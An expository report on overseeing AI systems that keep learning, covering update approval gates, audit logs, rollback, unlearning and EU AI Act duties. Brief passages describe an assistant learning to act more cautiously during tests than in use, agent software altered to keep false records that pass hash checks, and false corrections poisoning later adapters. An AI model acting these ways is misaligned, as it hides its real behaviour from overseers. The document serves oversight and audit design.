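*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the effect with small language models that answered questions while another model edited their prompts. The usual rule kept any edit that raised the score on a fixed set of 40 problems. When one helpful edit was hidden among many useless ones, 30 to 42 per cent of the edits it accepted brought no improvement on new problems. When no edit offered a real improvement, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run.

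PACE replaces this rule with a betting game. It starts with a stake of 1 and gives both versions the same problems. If only the candidate answers correctly, the stake is multiplied by 1.5, and if only the current version does, it is halved. If both are right or both are wrong, the stake stays the same. PACE accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6). A candidate that is no better has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, however often the evaluators check.

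In the test with one helpful edit, PACE accepted that edit and nothing else. But the 5 per cent limit applies to each candidate separately, so a bad one could still pass if enough are tested. Lonkar limits the error across the whole series by requiring more evidence for each new candidate. In one example, the audit sample for a single measure grows from 16,913 cases for the first candidate to 46,386 for the hundredth.

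### Judges that make mistakes

Evaluators cannot read thousands of letters a month, so they will probably use another model to score them. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) includes a separate agent in its gate, which rejects edits that leak test answers into the harness or add too many worked examples. A separate judge prevents the system from grading its own work, but the judge may still favor the same kinds of output. It may also miss a correction that depends on a user's knowledge, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found.

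Lonkar simulated a judge that rated every candidate update 0.25 too high, while harmful candidates lowered the true score by 0.10. An approval gate that used the judge's scores without checking them for bias accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten, but a gate that first measured the bias against a more reliable method, such as careful human marking, accepted none.

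In the example where the first candidate needed 16,913 audit cases, the correction needed another 67,651 to measure the bias. The correction fails if those extra cases are unrepresentative. When the judge was 0.25 too generous on the audit but only 0.05 too generous on the cases used to check it, the corrected gate accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 series. The insurer would do better to use exact checks where it can, such as comparing a payment with the policy, and to save human markers for questions of judgement.

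### More versions than people can review

Cursor's training loop has, at its fastest, finished every five hours. A loop running at that rate could produce up to about 34 versions a week. One full-time reviewer would have about 70 minutes for each version, and around three-quarters of them would be ready outside working hours. Testing each version on 3,900 fresh refusal cases would take more than 130,000 cases a week for that measure alone.

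People may also check less carefully as they get used to approving. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of a person's reviews, the average approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 in the later half.

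Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the rise in approvals over those seven months is habit under a growing workload. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. This does not prove their explanation, and the agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals. Yu's team suggests rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals.

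Companies can respond to a backlog by automating the review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company where AI tools produced code faster than people could check it. The company eventually began sending many changes through AI review and automatic approval. The share of changes it accepted barely moved, but that is weak evidence about quality because the standard for acceptance had changed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues for limiting how much material enters review, because approval becomes a formality when the volume stays above what reviewers can handle.

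### Approval according to risk

Risk-tiered approval saves people's attention for the changes that could do most harm. Lonkar recommends assigning each change to a tier before testing it, so that nobody can move an update to an easier tier after seeing a bad result. The insurer might use three:

| Tier | Example | Testing | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A new greeting in one team's letters | Automatic tests | Automatic, with a supervisor checking a sample later |
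| Medium | A change to which past letters the assistant looks up | Automatic tests and a canary | One supervisor who did not propose it |
| High | A new adapter, a payment limit or a rule about evidence | Full audit with fresh cases, shadow mode and a canary | All supervisors |

Low-tier changes would be released without human review, so the insurer would have to amend its allow-list, which currently requires a supervisor to approve every change to team instructions. The low tier would also depend on sorting changes correctly. The typing error that turned £500 into £5,000 altered one character, and software that rated risk by the size of an edit would put it in the low tier. It would be safer to put any edit that affects a number, a deadline or a customer's rights in a higher tier. People in a hurry might still split a large change into several small ones.

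Tiers do little to speed up changes to weights. Nobody can read a new adapter and confirm that it affects only greetings, so every adapter belongs in the high tier, however harmless its training examples look. An organisation that retrains every five hours and releases every version has to let software approve most of them, though people can still choose the tests and margins.

Because the working and serving versions are separate, the insurer could also train the working version 34 times a week but submit only the latest candidate for testing and approval, once a week or once a month. Corrections would take longer to reach users, and training would rely on the out-of-date feedback that Cursor's short cycle helps to avoid. The insurer already trains its adapter monthly, so its supervisors make 12 release decisions a year, and it can fix an urgent mistake by changing the team instructions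 before the next adapter is released.

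## Logging, periodic review and undoing changes

A gate tests one update at a time, before release. The insurer must also be able to show later what changed and why, notice harm that builds up over months, and reverse an update that turns out to be wrong. For all of this, it needs good records made at the time of each change.

### What a log entry contains

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which version the customer used, which prompt that version had and who approved it. In many organisations, that information is scattered across training software, configuration files and emails. An audit trail puts it in one time-ordered log, which records human decisions such as approvals and waivers alongside technical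 events such as training runs.

The table shows the insurer's entry for the handler's correction about plumber's reports, after the household supervisor approved it for the team instructions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 4117; 3 November 2026, 14:20 |
| Trigger | Correction to a draft letter about a burst pipe, with a link to the correction |
| Signal type | Correction to a draft |
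| Role | Claims handler, account H-212 |
| Component | Household team instructions |
| Reach | Household team |
| Version before | 14, with its fingerprint |
| Version after | 15, with its fingerprint |
| Test results | Passed all 60 automatic checks, with a link to the results |
| Approver | Household supervisor, because the £500 limit matches the claims policy |
| Expiry | 3 November 2027, or when the limit changes |
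| Built on | Version 14 only |

The role, signal type, component and reach are the four properties in the allow-list, so an auditor can check whether the list permitted this change. On the expiry date, the supervisor either renews the rule or removes it. An adapter's approval expires instead, and the insurer must retest the adapter to keep using it. The entry for an adapter also needs a link to the record of the corrections that went into the adapter.

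*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of questions for companies that use AI in hiring, asks how a company will retain the system's state before and after a modification. The insurer has to keep the file for version 14 as well as its fingerprint, because the fingerprint can identify that version but not recreate it.

Rejected updates also need entries, because somebody might keep resubmitting an update until it passes. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a self-adjusting system for video models. The system records every attempted change, including those it rejects. Each record contains fingerprints of the starting version, the proposal, the evidence and the resulting version, along with the decision and the reasons for it. The system also rejects a proposal if its starting version is no longer current. If two supervisors edited version 14 at once, the slower one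 would have to redo the edit on version 15.

Finally, the insurer should store the version numbers of the model, adapter and instructions with every letter. Ghifiardi and Rachman's model files changed during a test, and they now exclude any run in which this information is missing or has changed.

### Hash-chaining

Anyone who can edit the log could rewrite its history, and hash-chaining makes such edits detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and changing one character of the data produces a different hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

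*h*ᵢ = hash(entry *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

If somebody changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one used in entry 41. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later hash.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a version in which calculating a valid hash requires a secret key. The check detected all 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries in ten-entry logs, but the simulated attackers did not have the key. An insider who had it could rewrite everything from entry 40 onwards and produce a chain that looked valid. They could also delete the last few entries, because a shorter chain is still valid. The insurer could detect such changes by sending the latest hash to its outside auditor every night. Any later change to the entries it covers would then produce a mismatch.

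According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a hash can only help to prove that a record existed and has not changed. It does not prove who wrote the record, whether they had authority or whether the contents are true. If the model owner falsely logs that the supervisors approved an adapter, the hash chain will preserve the false statement.

### Changes that never reached the log

A valid chain can also be missing entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

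In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered an AI coding tool so that it kept false records. It left out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and inserted an invented sentence in another 14, yet its hash chain passed verification in all 28. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, omitted some of the model's actions from its records in 19 of 28 runs, though no one had altered it.

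Human readers missed most alterations, even when reading carefully. When the researchers changed one detail in each of 115 records, a panel of readers flagged 37 per cent of the altered copies and 10 per cent of the originals. The researchers had much more success using a second log, kept outside the agent's software, that recorded what passed between that software and the model. In one test, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

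Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why an independent record is necessary. Two months can have identical logs even if every change in one month was approved and somebody in the other made an unapproved change and left it out of the log. An auditor who has only the log can't tell the months apart, however securely the insurer has chained its entries.

Zhao recommends fixing a claim's wording, its period, the records that would settle it and the people who write those records before anyone looks at the evidence. The insurer might claim that every adapter that served customers in November had all the supervisors' approval before release. Two records would settle this: an approval log kept by the team that manages staff logins, and a log from the IT department's gateway showing which adapter drafted each letter. There are three possible verdicts:

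- **Contradicted:** the gateway log contains an adapter that has no approval in a complete approval log. One such case is enough.
- **Supported:** the gateway captured every letter, and each adapter it recorded had an earlier approval.
- **Undecidable:** a record that the auditor needs is missing, for example because the gateway log for one day is lost.

Each approval has to include the adapter's fingerprint, because a supervisor's click on "approve" does not show which file they approved. The click also doesn't show whether they understood the test results. Zhao's example of an agent that sends emails is constructed, so nobody has yet measured how well auditors do with this method.

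### Personal data in the log

The insurer collects about 3,000 corrections a month, so a complete log would grow by about 36,000 entries a year, many of them linked to letters about named customers. It would also record every mistake that a handler corrected. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs should not become a way to justify surveillance of workers or users. They recommend recording facts about an event instead of its full text where possible, and logging each time somebody looks at the log.

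Deleting a customer's letter from an entry in a hash-chained log would break the chain. The insurer can avoid this by keeping the text in a separate encrypted store and putting only a link and a hash in the log. When the text is no longer needed and any legal minimum retention period has passed, the insurer destroys the encryption key. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* calls this cryptographic erasure and recommends recording what was deleted, when and on whose authority.

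A hash of a short phrase can still reveal it, because someone could hash a list of common diagnoses and look for a match. The software should therefore add a long random number to the text before hashing it, keep that number with the encrypted text, and destroy both together.

Deleting the text also prevents an auditor from judging whether a correction was sensible, though the auditor can still confirm that it existed. A reasonable compromise is to keep the text for as long as any adapter trained on it might be in use or under investigation, and to keep the rest of the entry longer.

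### When evaluations expire

The log may show that the assistant passed its safety tests in January, but those results may no longer describe the assistant in June. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes three ways that CodeBot, its fictional coding assistant, could drift away from its original evaluation without an attack:

- It learns about hacking techniques from legitimate conversations with security researchers.
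- It learns that users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so it refuses less often.
- It learns to recognise the style of a test and behaves more cautiously during tests than in ordinary use.

Testing more often would not fully solve the problem, because a model that learns from every conversation also learns from the tests. It might learn to pass them without becoming safer.

The Oxford post proposes four responses. **Drift bounds** would limit how far a model may move from its evaluated state before it needs a new evaluation. **Update logs** would record what the model learned, so that investigators could study how its behaviour changed. **Separated components** would keep the parts responsible for safe behaviour fixed while others learned. **Continuous certification** would replace a single approval with ongoing monitoring that regulators could follow in real time.

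The post says none of these ideas is fully developed, and it offers no measurements of how quickly evaluations expire. Separated components may be the hardest to achieve, since a frozen part can lose its effect when another part changes. A drift bound also needs a suitable measure of distance. Measuring how far the weights have moved would be easy but could mislead, because a small change might affect refusals while a larger one affected only the assistant's tone.

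The argument applies most strongly to systems that are never paused for testing, such as the CLaaS prototype. The insurer freezes each adapter before testing it, so customers get the same adapter it tested. But the insurer's personal memories and team instructions keep changing between releases, and its adapters can still get worse from one release to the next, even though each is tested.

### Small losses that add up

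Suppose the insurer accepts any adapter whose rate of correct refusals is no more than half a percentage point below the previous adapter's. If each new adapter lowers the rate by exactly that much, 20 adapters in a row can pass while the rate falls by 10 points in total.

| Version | Correct refusals | Change from previous version | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98.0% | – | – |
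| Adapter 1 | 97.5% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Adapter 2 | 97.0% | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Adapter 3 | 96.5% | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Adapter 20 | 88.0% | −0.5 | −10.0 |

If the insurer also allows a total loss of no more than one point from the baseline, adapter 3 fails.

Drug regulators know this problem as bio-creep. It can happen when a trial shows that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, and a later trial uses the new drug as its comparison. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same risk for medical software that learns. In their simulations, bio-creep happened regularly under simple approval policies that did not control the error rate. Policies that controlled it reduced the risk without blocking many useful updates.

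A baseline comparison is not enough by itself either, so the insurer's gate also compares each new adapter with the current version. Suppose the share of drafts that handlers accept without edits rises from 62 per cent to 75 per cent over a year, and the next adapter reduces it to 65 per cent. That adapter still beats the baseline, but it undoes most of the year's improvement.

The risk of passing a bad update by chance also grows with each update tested. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) divides a fixed total risk among the planned updates. If a limit of 5 per cent a year were split evenly across 12 adapters, each test could carry a risk of about 0.4 per cent.

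*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) uses a stricter check that reruns every case in its test collection and fails the system if any case gets worse by more than a set amount, even if the others improve. This depends on a reliable scorer, because if random variation made each of 1,000 cases look that much worse 1 per cent of the time, almost every update would fail.

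The insurer should rerun the baseline on current cases, because comparing a new adapter with the baseline's old score could be misleading. After a winter of floods, for example, claims may be harder than when the insurer first tested the baseline. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that some statistical protections against gradual decline work only if the data stay similar over time. The insurer may eventually need a new baseline, but it should adopt one only after a full evaluation and keep the old one for comparison.

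### Update opacity

An update can pass every test and still confuse the people who use the system. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses cases in which even expert users can't tell why a new version gives a different answer to the same input. In its example, a system helps hospital doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. After eight months, the provider retrains it because the hospitals' scanners have changed. Its overall accuracy improves slightly, but it now recommends transferring some elderly patients more often. The doctors had learned when to trust the old version, and nobody has told them that this has changed.

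Announcing every update would not help, because busy staff would stop reading the announcements. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users when

Δ(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*t*ᵢ)) > ε

where *m*(*t*₀) is a list of measurements from when the system entered service, *m*(*t*ᵢ) is the same list after an update, Δ is a measure of the difference between them and ε is a threshold. In the simplest version, Δ adds up the absolute changes. Suppose the insurer's assistant used to request evidence on 20 per cent of small claims and pass 10 per cent of all claims to handlers. If those figures became 26 and 12 per cent, Δ would be 6 + 2 = 8 percentage points. With a threshold of 5, the insurer would have to tell its staff.

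The rule works only if the list includes the right measurements. In the stroke example, a list with only overall accuracy would not have shown the change for elderly patients. The rule also compares every update with the original system, so once the difference passes the threshold, it can trigger an announcement for each later update, even one that changes nothing. The insurer should compare each update with the previous version to decide what the announcement says.

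Ferrario and Hatherley recommend giving different people different amounts of detail about a model update. A handler might see one line above a draft: "Updated 1 December. The assistant now asks for photographs more often on small motor claims." The supervisor would get a summary of the affected claims, and an auditor would get the full test results. The proposal also requires a record that the relevant people received the information. It has not been tested with users.

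### Comparing two versions

Somebody has to find out what changed before writing that line. Researchers have developed methods, known as model diffing, to search for changes that ordinary tests miss.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Another language model described the differences between each pair of answers, and software grouped similar descriptions together. A language model then summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". The researchers tested these hypotheses on 500 other prompts.

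They compared a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with the stable version and found changes that Google had not documented. For example, the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent. The method also detected that a model trained on risky financial advice had started giving harmful advice, although this showed up in only 3.4 per cent of test cases. But it missed the hidden behaviour of a model trained to assume its user was a woman, because that assumption hardly ever appeared in the answers. The insurer would need to include prompts in which unfair treatment could show up, such as pairs of claims that differ only in the customer's name.

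Other methods compare the models' internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trains a tool to describe two models in terms of shared and separate features, which are recurring patterns of activity. One feature found only in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B was connected with refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. The paper compared different models rather than successive versions of one. The Oxford post expresses hope that similar tools will one day check whether the mechanism behind refusals has survived an update, but says that mature methods for this do not exist yet.

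If an outside supplier runs the base model, the insurer may not know that a new version exists. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions for judging suppliers, including whether customers can stay on an exact version, whether each response identifies the version that produced it, and whether the list of changes covers refusals and safety filters. The insurer could require these in its contract.

It could also check for itself. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the researchers calculated

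*S* = average over tokens of |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are token *i*'s average log probabilities in two batches of responses. They then shuffled the responses between the batches many times to see how often chance alone produced a difference as large as *S*.

This method detected changes as small as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes across 189 services that provide access to models. They asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed the details.

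The method cannot show what changed or whether the change matters. Only 23 per cent of the reachable services on one large platform supplied the probabilities it needs. It was also much less sensitive to LoRA training, which makes smaller changes to the model. The insurer could use it as a cheap way to detect changes to its supplier's base model, and compare file fingerprints to detect changes to its own adapters.

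### A review for the insurer

The insurer needs regular reviews because some harms will not set off any alarm. One possible timetable is:

| How often | What reviewers examine | Who conducts the review |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 300 random letters, and 100 more about refused claims or customers who may face discrimination | Two experienced handlers from outside the teams concerned |
| Every three months | 20 letters traced back through the log, all expired entries, and a sample of automatic approvals | The compliance department |
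| Yearly | A full comparison with the baseline, the allow-list, and a practice rollback | An outside auditor |

If a fault affects 1 per cent of letters, reviewers who read a random sample of 300 have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one faulty letter. If it affects 0.1 per cent, the chance is only 26 per cent, so the reviewers also read letters from groups where a fault would do most harm. Both figures assume that reviewers recognise every fault they see.

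Some events should trigger a review immediately:

- The assistant shows anyone another customer's file.
- A protected measure falls more than one point below the baseline.
- The share of claims passed to handlers changes by more than a quarter.
- The ombudsman upholds two complaints about the same kind of letter.
- The log fails verification, or the supplier's model changes without notice.
- An attacker takes over the account of someone who has contributed corrections.

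The model owner and supervisors should answer the reviewers' questions but should not choose the samples or write the findings. Reviewers should be able to pause learning, quarantine a memory or instruction, and restore the last approved version without waiting for a committee to meet or needing the model owner's agreement. They should not be able to introduce a new update, because that would let them bypass the gate. Since an old version may have faults, they should restore only versions that the insurer has not withdrawn.

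The practice rollback would show whether these powers work. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and the insurer should find out before an emergency how long its own rollback would take.

### Deleting a memory or restoring a version

A written memory is the easiest change to undo, since deleting it removes it from later answers. But the assistant might save the same memory again if it can still read the conversation or email it came from. The insurer can prevent this by also blocking that source. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes quarantining an update from retiring it. Quarantine suits a suspicious memory better than immediate deletion, because the assistant stops using the memory but investigators can still examine it.

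Restoring an earlier adapter is also quick if the insurer has kept the file. But the assistant's behaviour depends on the adapter, the instructions and the base model together, so restoring October's adapter while keeping December's instructions may create a combination that nobody has tested. The insurer should therefore save and restore all three as a set. Supervisors can then add urgent corrections from November and December to the team instructions until a new adapter is ready.

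The insurer also has to deal with the letters that a bad adapter has already drafted. It can use the version numbers stored with the letters to find the affected customers and reconsider their claims.

### Finding later updates built on a bad one

Suppose the insurer discovers in December that an attacker used a handler's account to submit 40 false corrections in September. The insurer trained September's adapter on those corrections, then trained October's and November's adapters on top of it. Deleting September's adapter would not undo the effect of the false corrections, because customers are now using November's adapter.

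The bad lesson may also have spread through letters the assistant drafted, if handlers approved them as training examples or a supervisor copied a sentence from one into the team instructions. In Lin and colleagues' agents, harmful skills similarly spread through the skills derived from them.

The "built on" field in the log makes a systematic search possible:

1. Mark the 40 false corrections.
2. Mark every update that used a marked item as its starting version or as training material.
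3. Repeat step 2 until it finds nothing new.
4. Quarantine the marked updates and decide which to rebuild.

The search will miss anything somebody copied by hand without recording the source. It may also mark far more than necessary, since every later adapter descends from September's. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes the related point that only a sequence of update records can show whether individual choices add up to drift.

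To repair the adapter, the model owner could go back to August's version and repeat the later training without the 40 corrections. Some other corrections may need checking too, because handlers wrote them in response to mistakes that the false corrections caused. The rebuilt adapter is a new candidate, so it has to pass the gate.

Occasional retraining from the original base model keeps these chains short. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* notes that a full retrain costs more than an incremental update but can avoid biases that build up over many updates, and that many organisations use both.

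### Removing one person's influence from the weights

A handler's corrections might have to come out of the weights because the account was compromised, or a customer might ask the insurer to erase their data. Removing the influence of particular training data from a model is called machine unlearning. The most reliable method is to train again without the data, and in 2021 Bourtoule and colleagues published a way to make that cheaper. It is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

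1. Divide the training data into separate parts, called shards.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Add each shard's data in slices, and save a copy of the model before each slice.
4. Combine the models' answers when somebody uses the system, for example by a vote.

To remove an example, the owner finds the one model that trained on it, goes back to the copy saved before training on that example's slice, and retrains from there without the example. With ten equal shards, this takes at most a tenth of the full training.

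Sharding saves less as requests accumulate. If ten requests fall at random among ten shards, they affect 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5 shards on average. The insurer could reduce that number by keeping all of one handler's corrections in the same shard. But each model would still learn from only a tenth of the data, and the ten models' outputs are hard to combine by voting when the task is to word a letter.

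*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) pursues exact deletion in language models with billions of weights, but most methods for language models are approximate. They adjust the finished model to perform worse on the unwanted material while trying to preserve everything else.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested how long the effect of unlearning lasts. In one experiment, a model with 6 billion weights was 78.9 per cent accurate on the material it was supposed to forget. One unlearning method reduced this to between 66.2 and 71.0 per cent, depending on the settings. After brief training on the same material, accuracy returned to about 77 per cent.

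That test is severe because it teaches the model the forgotten material again, and even a model that had never seen the material would learn something from it. But Xu and colleagues found that other data, including unrelated text, could also restore the forgotten material, though more slowly. This is a serious weakness for a system that trains every month, since ordinary updates might bring back what the insurer had removed. Long series of removal requests could also damage the rest of the model, in some cases permanently. The researchers found one case of targeted forgetting that seemed irreversible, so lasting removal may be possible, though it is not yet routine.

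Compressing a model can also reverse unlearning. Companies often round weights to 4-bit numbers to save memory. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites earlier work in which this rounding restored up to 83 per cent of the forgotten knowledge, and explains why. In one model with 8 billion weights, unlearning changed each weight by about 0.000001, but the rounded values were about 0.00084 apart, so rounding erased most of the changes.

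Newer methods may hold up better under compression. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its results generally survived both 8-bit and 4-bit compression, although the 4-bit version was somewhat less useful. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) uses several stress tests, including compressing the model, retraining it on related material that excludes the test questions, and looking for traces of the forgotten information in its internal activity.

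The insurer should retrain its adapter instead of relying on approximate unlearning, because the adapter is small, the insurer has all the training data, and the base model never saw the corrections. The insurer cannot retrain the base model, so if a supplier says it has removed a customer's data from that model, the insurer should ask for results from all three stress tests, run on the compressed version that its customers use.

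## What the law requires of systems that keep learning

An organisation can choose many of its controls on learning, but the law requires some. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, has specific rules for AI systems that keep learning after release. US medical-device law has a well-developed process for approving changes in advance, and data-protection law limits what any system may learn from its users.

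### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

The AI Act sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and supplies it under its own name. A deployer, which uses the system in its work, has fewer duties.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that providers need were late. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. The law firm Cooley lists the duties that kept their original dates.

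| Duty | Start date | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| Documentation and other duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force; models released before that date have until August 2027 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | Postponed |
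| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Postponed |

The invented insurer is British, so the Act would affect its assistant only if, for example, it also sold policies in Ireland. Even then, the assistant would probably not be high-risk, because the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not home and motor claims. If the insurer started using the assistant to price health policies, it would become high-risk and the insurer would take on a provider's duties.

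A high-risk system already on the market when these duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption is hard to apply to a system that keeps learning, because it is unclear from the amended article whether a series of small retrainings could add up to a significant design change. A provider that wanted to rely on the exemption would need a record of every update since the start date.

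### When an update counts as a new system

Before releasing a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

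The modified system then counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. If someone other than the original provider made the change, they become the new system's provider.

Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a system that continues to learn does not need a new assessment when its algorithm and performance change, as long as the provider determined those changes in advance and had them assessed. Without this exemption, a system that learned every day might need a new assessment every day. The provider must also describe the predetermined changes in the technical documentation.

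CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, concludes that learning from user interactions can qualify for this exception. The changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. CERRE illustrates the uncertain cases with a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants:

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
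|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool to choose employees for promotion, with new data and video analysis | Probably, unless the first assessment covered it |
| It retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications | Unclear, since results may shift between demographic groups |
| It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using the vendor's own settings | Unclear, although no code or training data has changed |
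| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it |

CERRE points out that the provider can influence these answers by how broadly it defines the first assessment. A provider that described its planned changes as "improvements based on user feedback" could try to exempt almost anything. An assessor should expect a more precise description, including how far each protected measure may fall and whose interactions may supply the learning signal. The exception does not expressly require a list of people or roles, but a provider can hardly predict what a system will learn without knowing whose interactions it will learn from.

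A planned change can also cause problems in other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk. A second uses that estimate to recommend doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The first system's provider retrains it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the other two were tested on the old scores, and the new ones have a different meaning. The alarm system may get worse although nobody has changed it, and none of the three has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

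The Act generally exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows providers to test high-risk systems on real users under certain conditions. CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models or lower-risk systems, and asks for guidance on common practices such as A/B tests. A provider therefore cannot assume that a canary release is exempt just because it calls the new version experimental.

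### Feedback loops

The European Commission's *Article 15* contains a duty specific to high-risk systems that continue to learn. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and take suitable measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims from each of two towns, and 5 per cent of each town's claims are fraudulent. Its assistant asks for extra evidence on 40 per cent of claims from the first town and 10 per cent from the second. If extra evidence always exposes fraud, handlers will find 20 fraudulent claims in the first town and 5 in the second. An adapter trained on these results could learn that fraud is four times as common in the first town, and ask for even more evidence there. The insurer could break this feedback loop by checking a random sample of claims from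 both towns and estimating fraud only from that sample.

AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, advises providers to apply these precautions to systems they retrain periodically as well as those that learn automatically during use. The advice would therefore cover a monthly adapter. In one of AESIA's examples, a police tool estimates whether a crime report is false. When the tool makes a mistake, officers can enter the correct answer, and the tool prepares an anonymised copy for later training. These corrections improve the provider's data only if they are right. An officer who trusts the tool too much may never correct it when it labels a genuine report false.

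In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret Article 15's robustness and cybersecurity requirements as resilience against disruptions to performance, and identify legal shortcomings in them. The feedback duty sets no numerical limit on bias, so a provider has to choose a measure and be ready to defend it.

### Logs and monitoring after release

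A high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system works in use. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly data-protection law, requires otherwise. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

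Six months may be too short a time to keep logs for a system that learns. If an insurer deleted January's log in July, it might be unable to trace a bad correction from January that still affected the adapter in December. The logging rules also do not expressly require a record of whose interaction caused each update. A provider could comply by recording what its system did and still be unable to tell who had changed it, unless it also kept a log of updates like the insurer's.

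Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse information about a system's performance throughout its life. The Omnibus did not postpone this article, but it will have little practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. Ferrario and Hatherley note that many changes will never require a new assessment but still alter how people ought to rely on a system. Monitoring therefore has to cover permitted changes as well.

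### The one-third threshold for general-purpose models

The Act regulates general-purpose models, such as the one the insurer's assistant runs on, separately from the systems that companies build with them. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) count everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. So a developer that retrained its model every five hours would not create a new model each time, but would have to keep the documentation current. If the model posed what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer would also have to assess that risk continuously.

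Different rules apply when a company modifies another company's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the modifying company becomes a provider of a general-purpose model only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Its duties then cover only the modification, including the new training data. These guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

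The original developer might not disclose how much computing power it used. According to the law firm Freshfields, a modifier that can't estimate this figure uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

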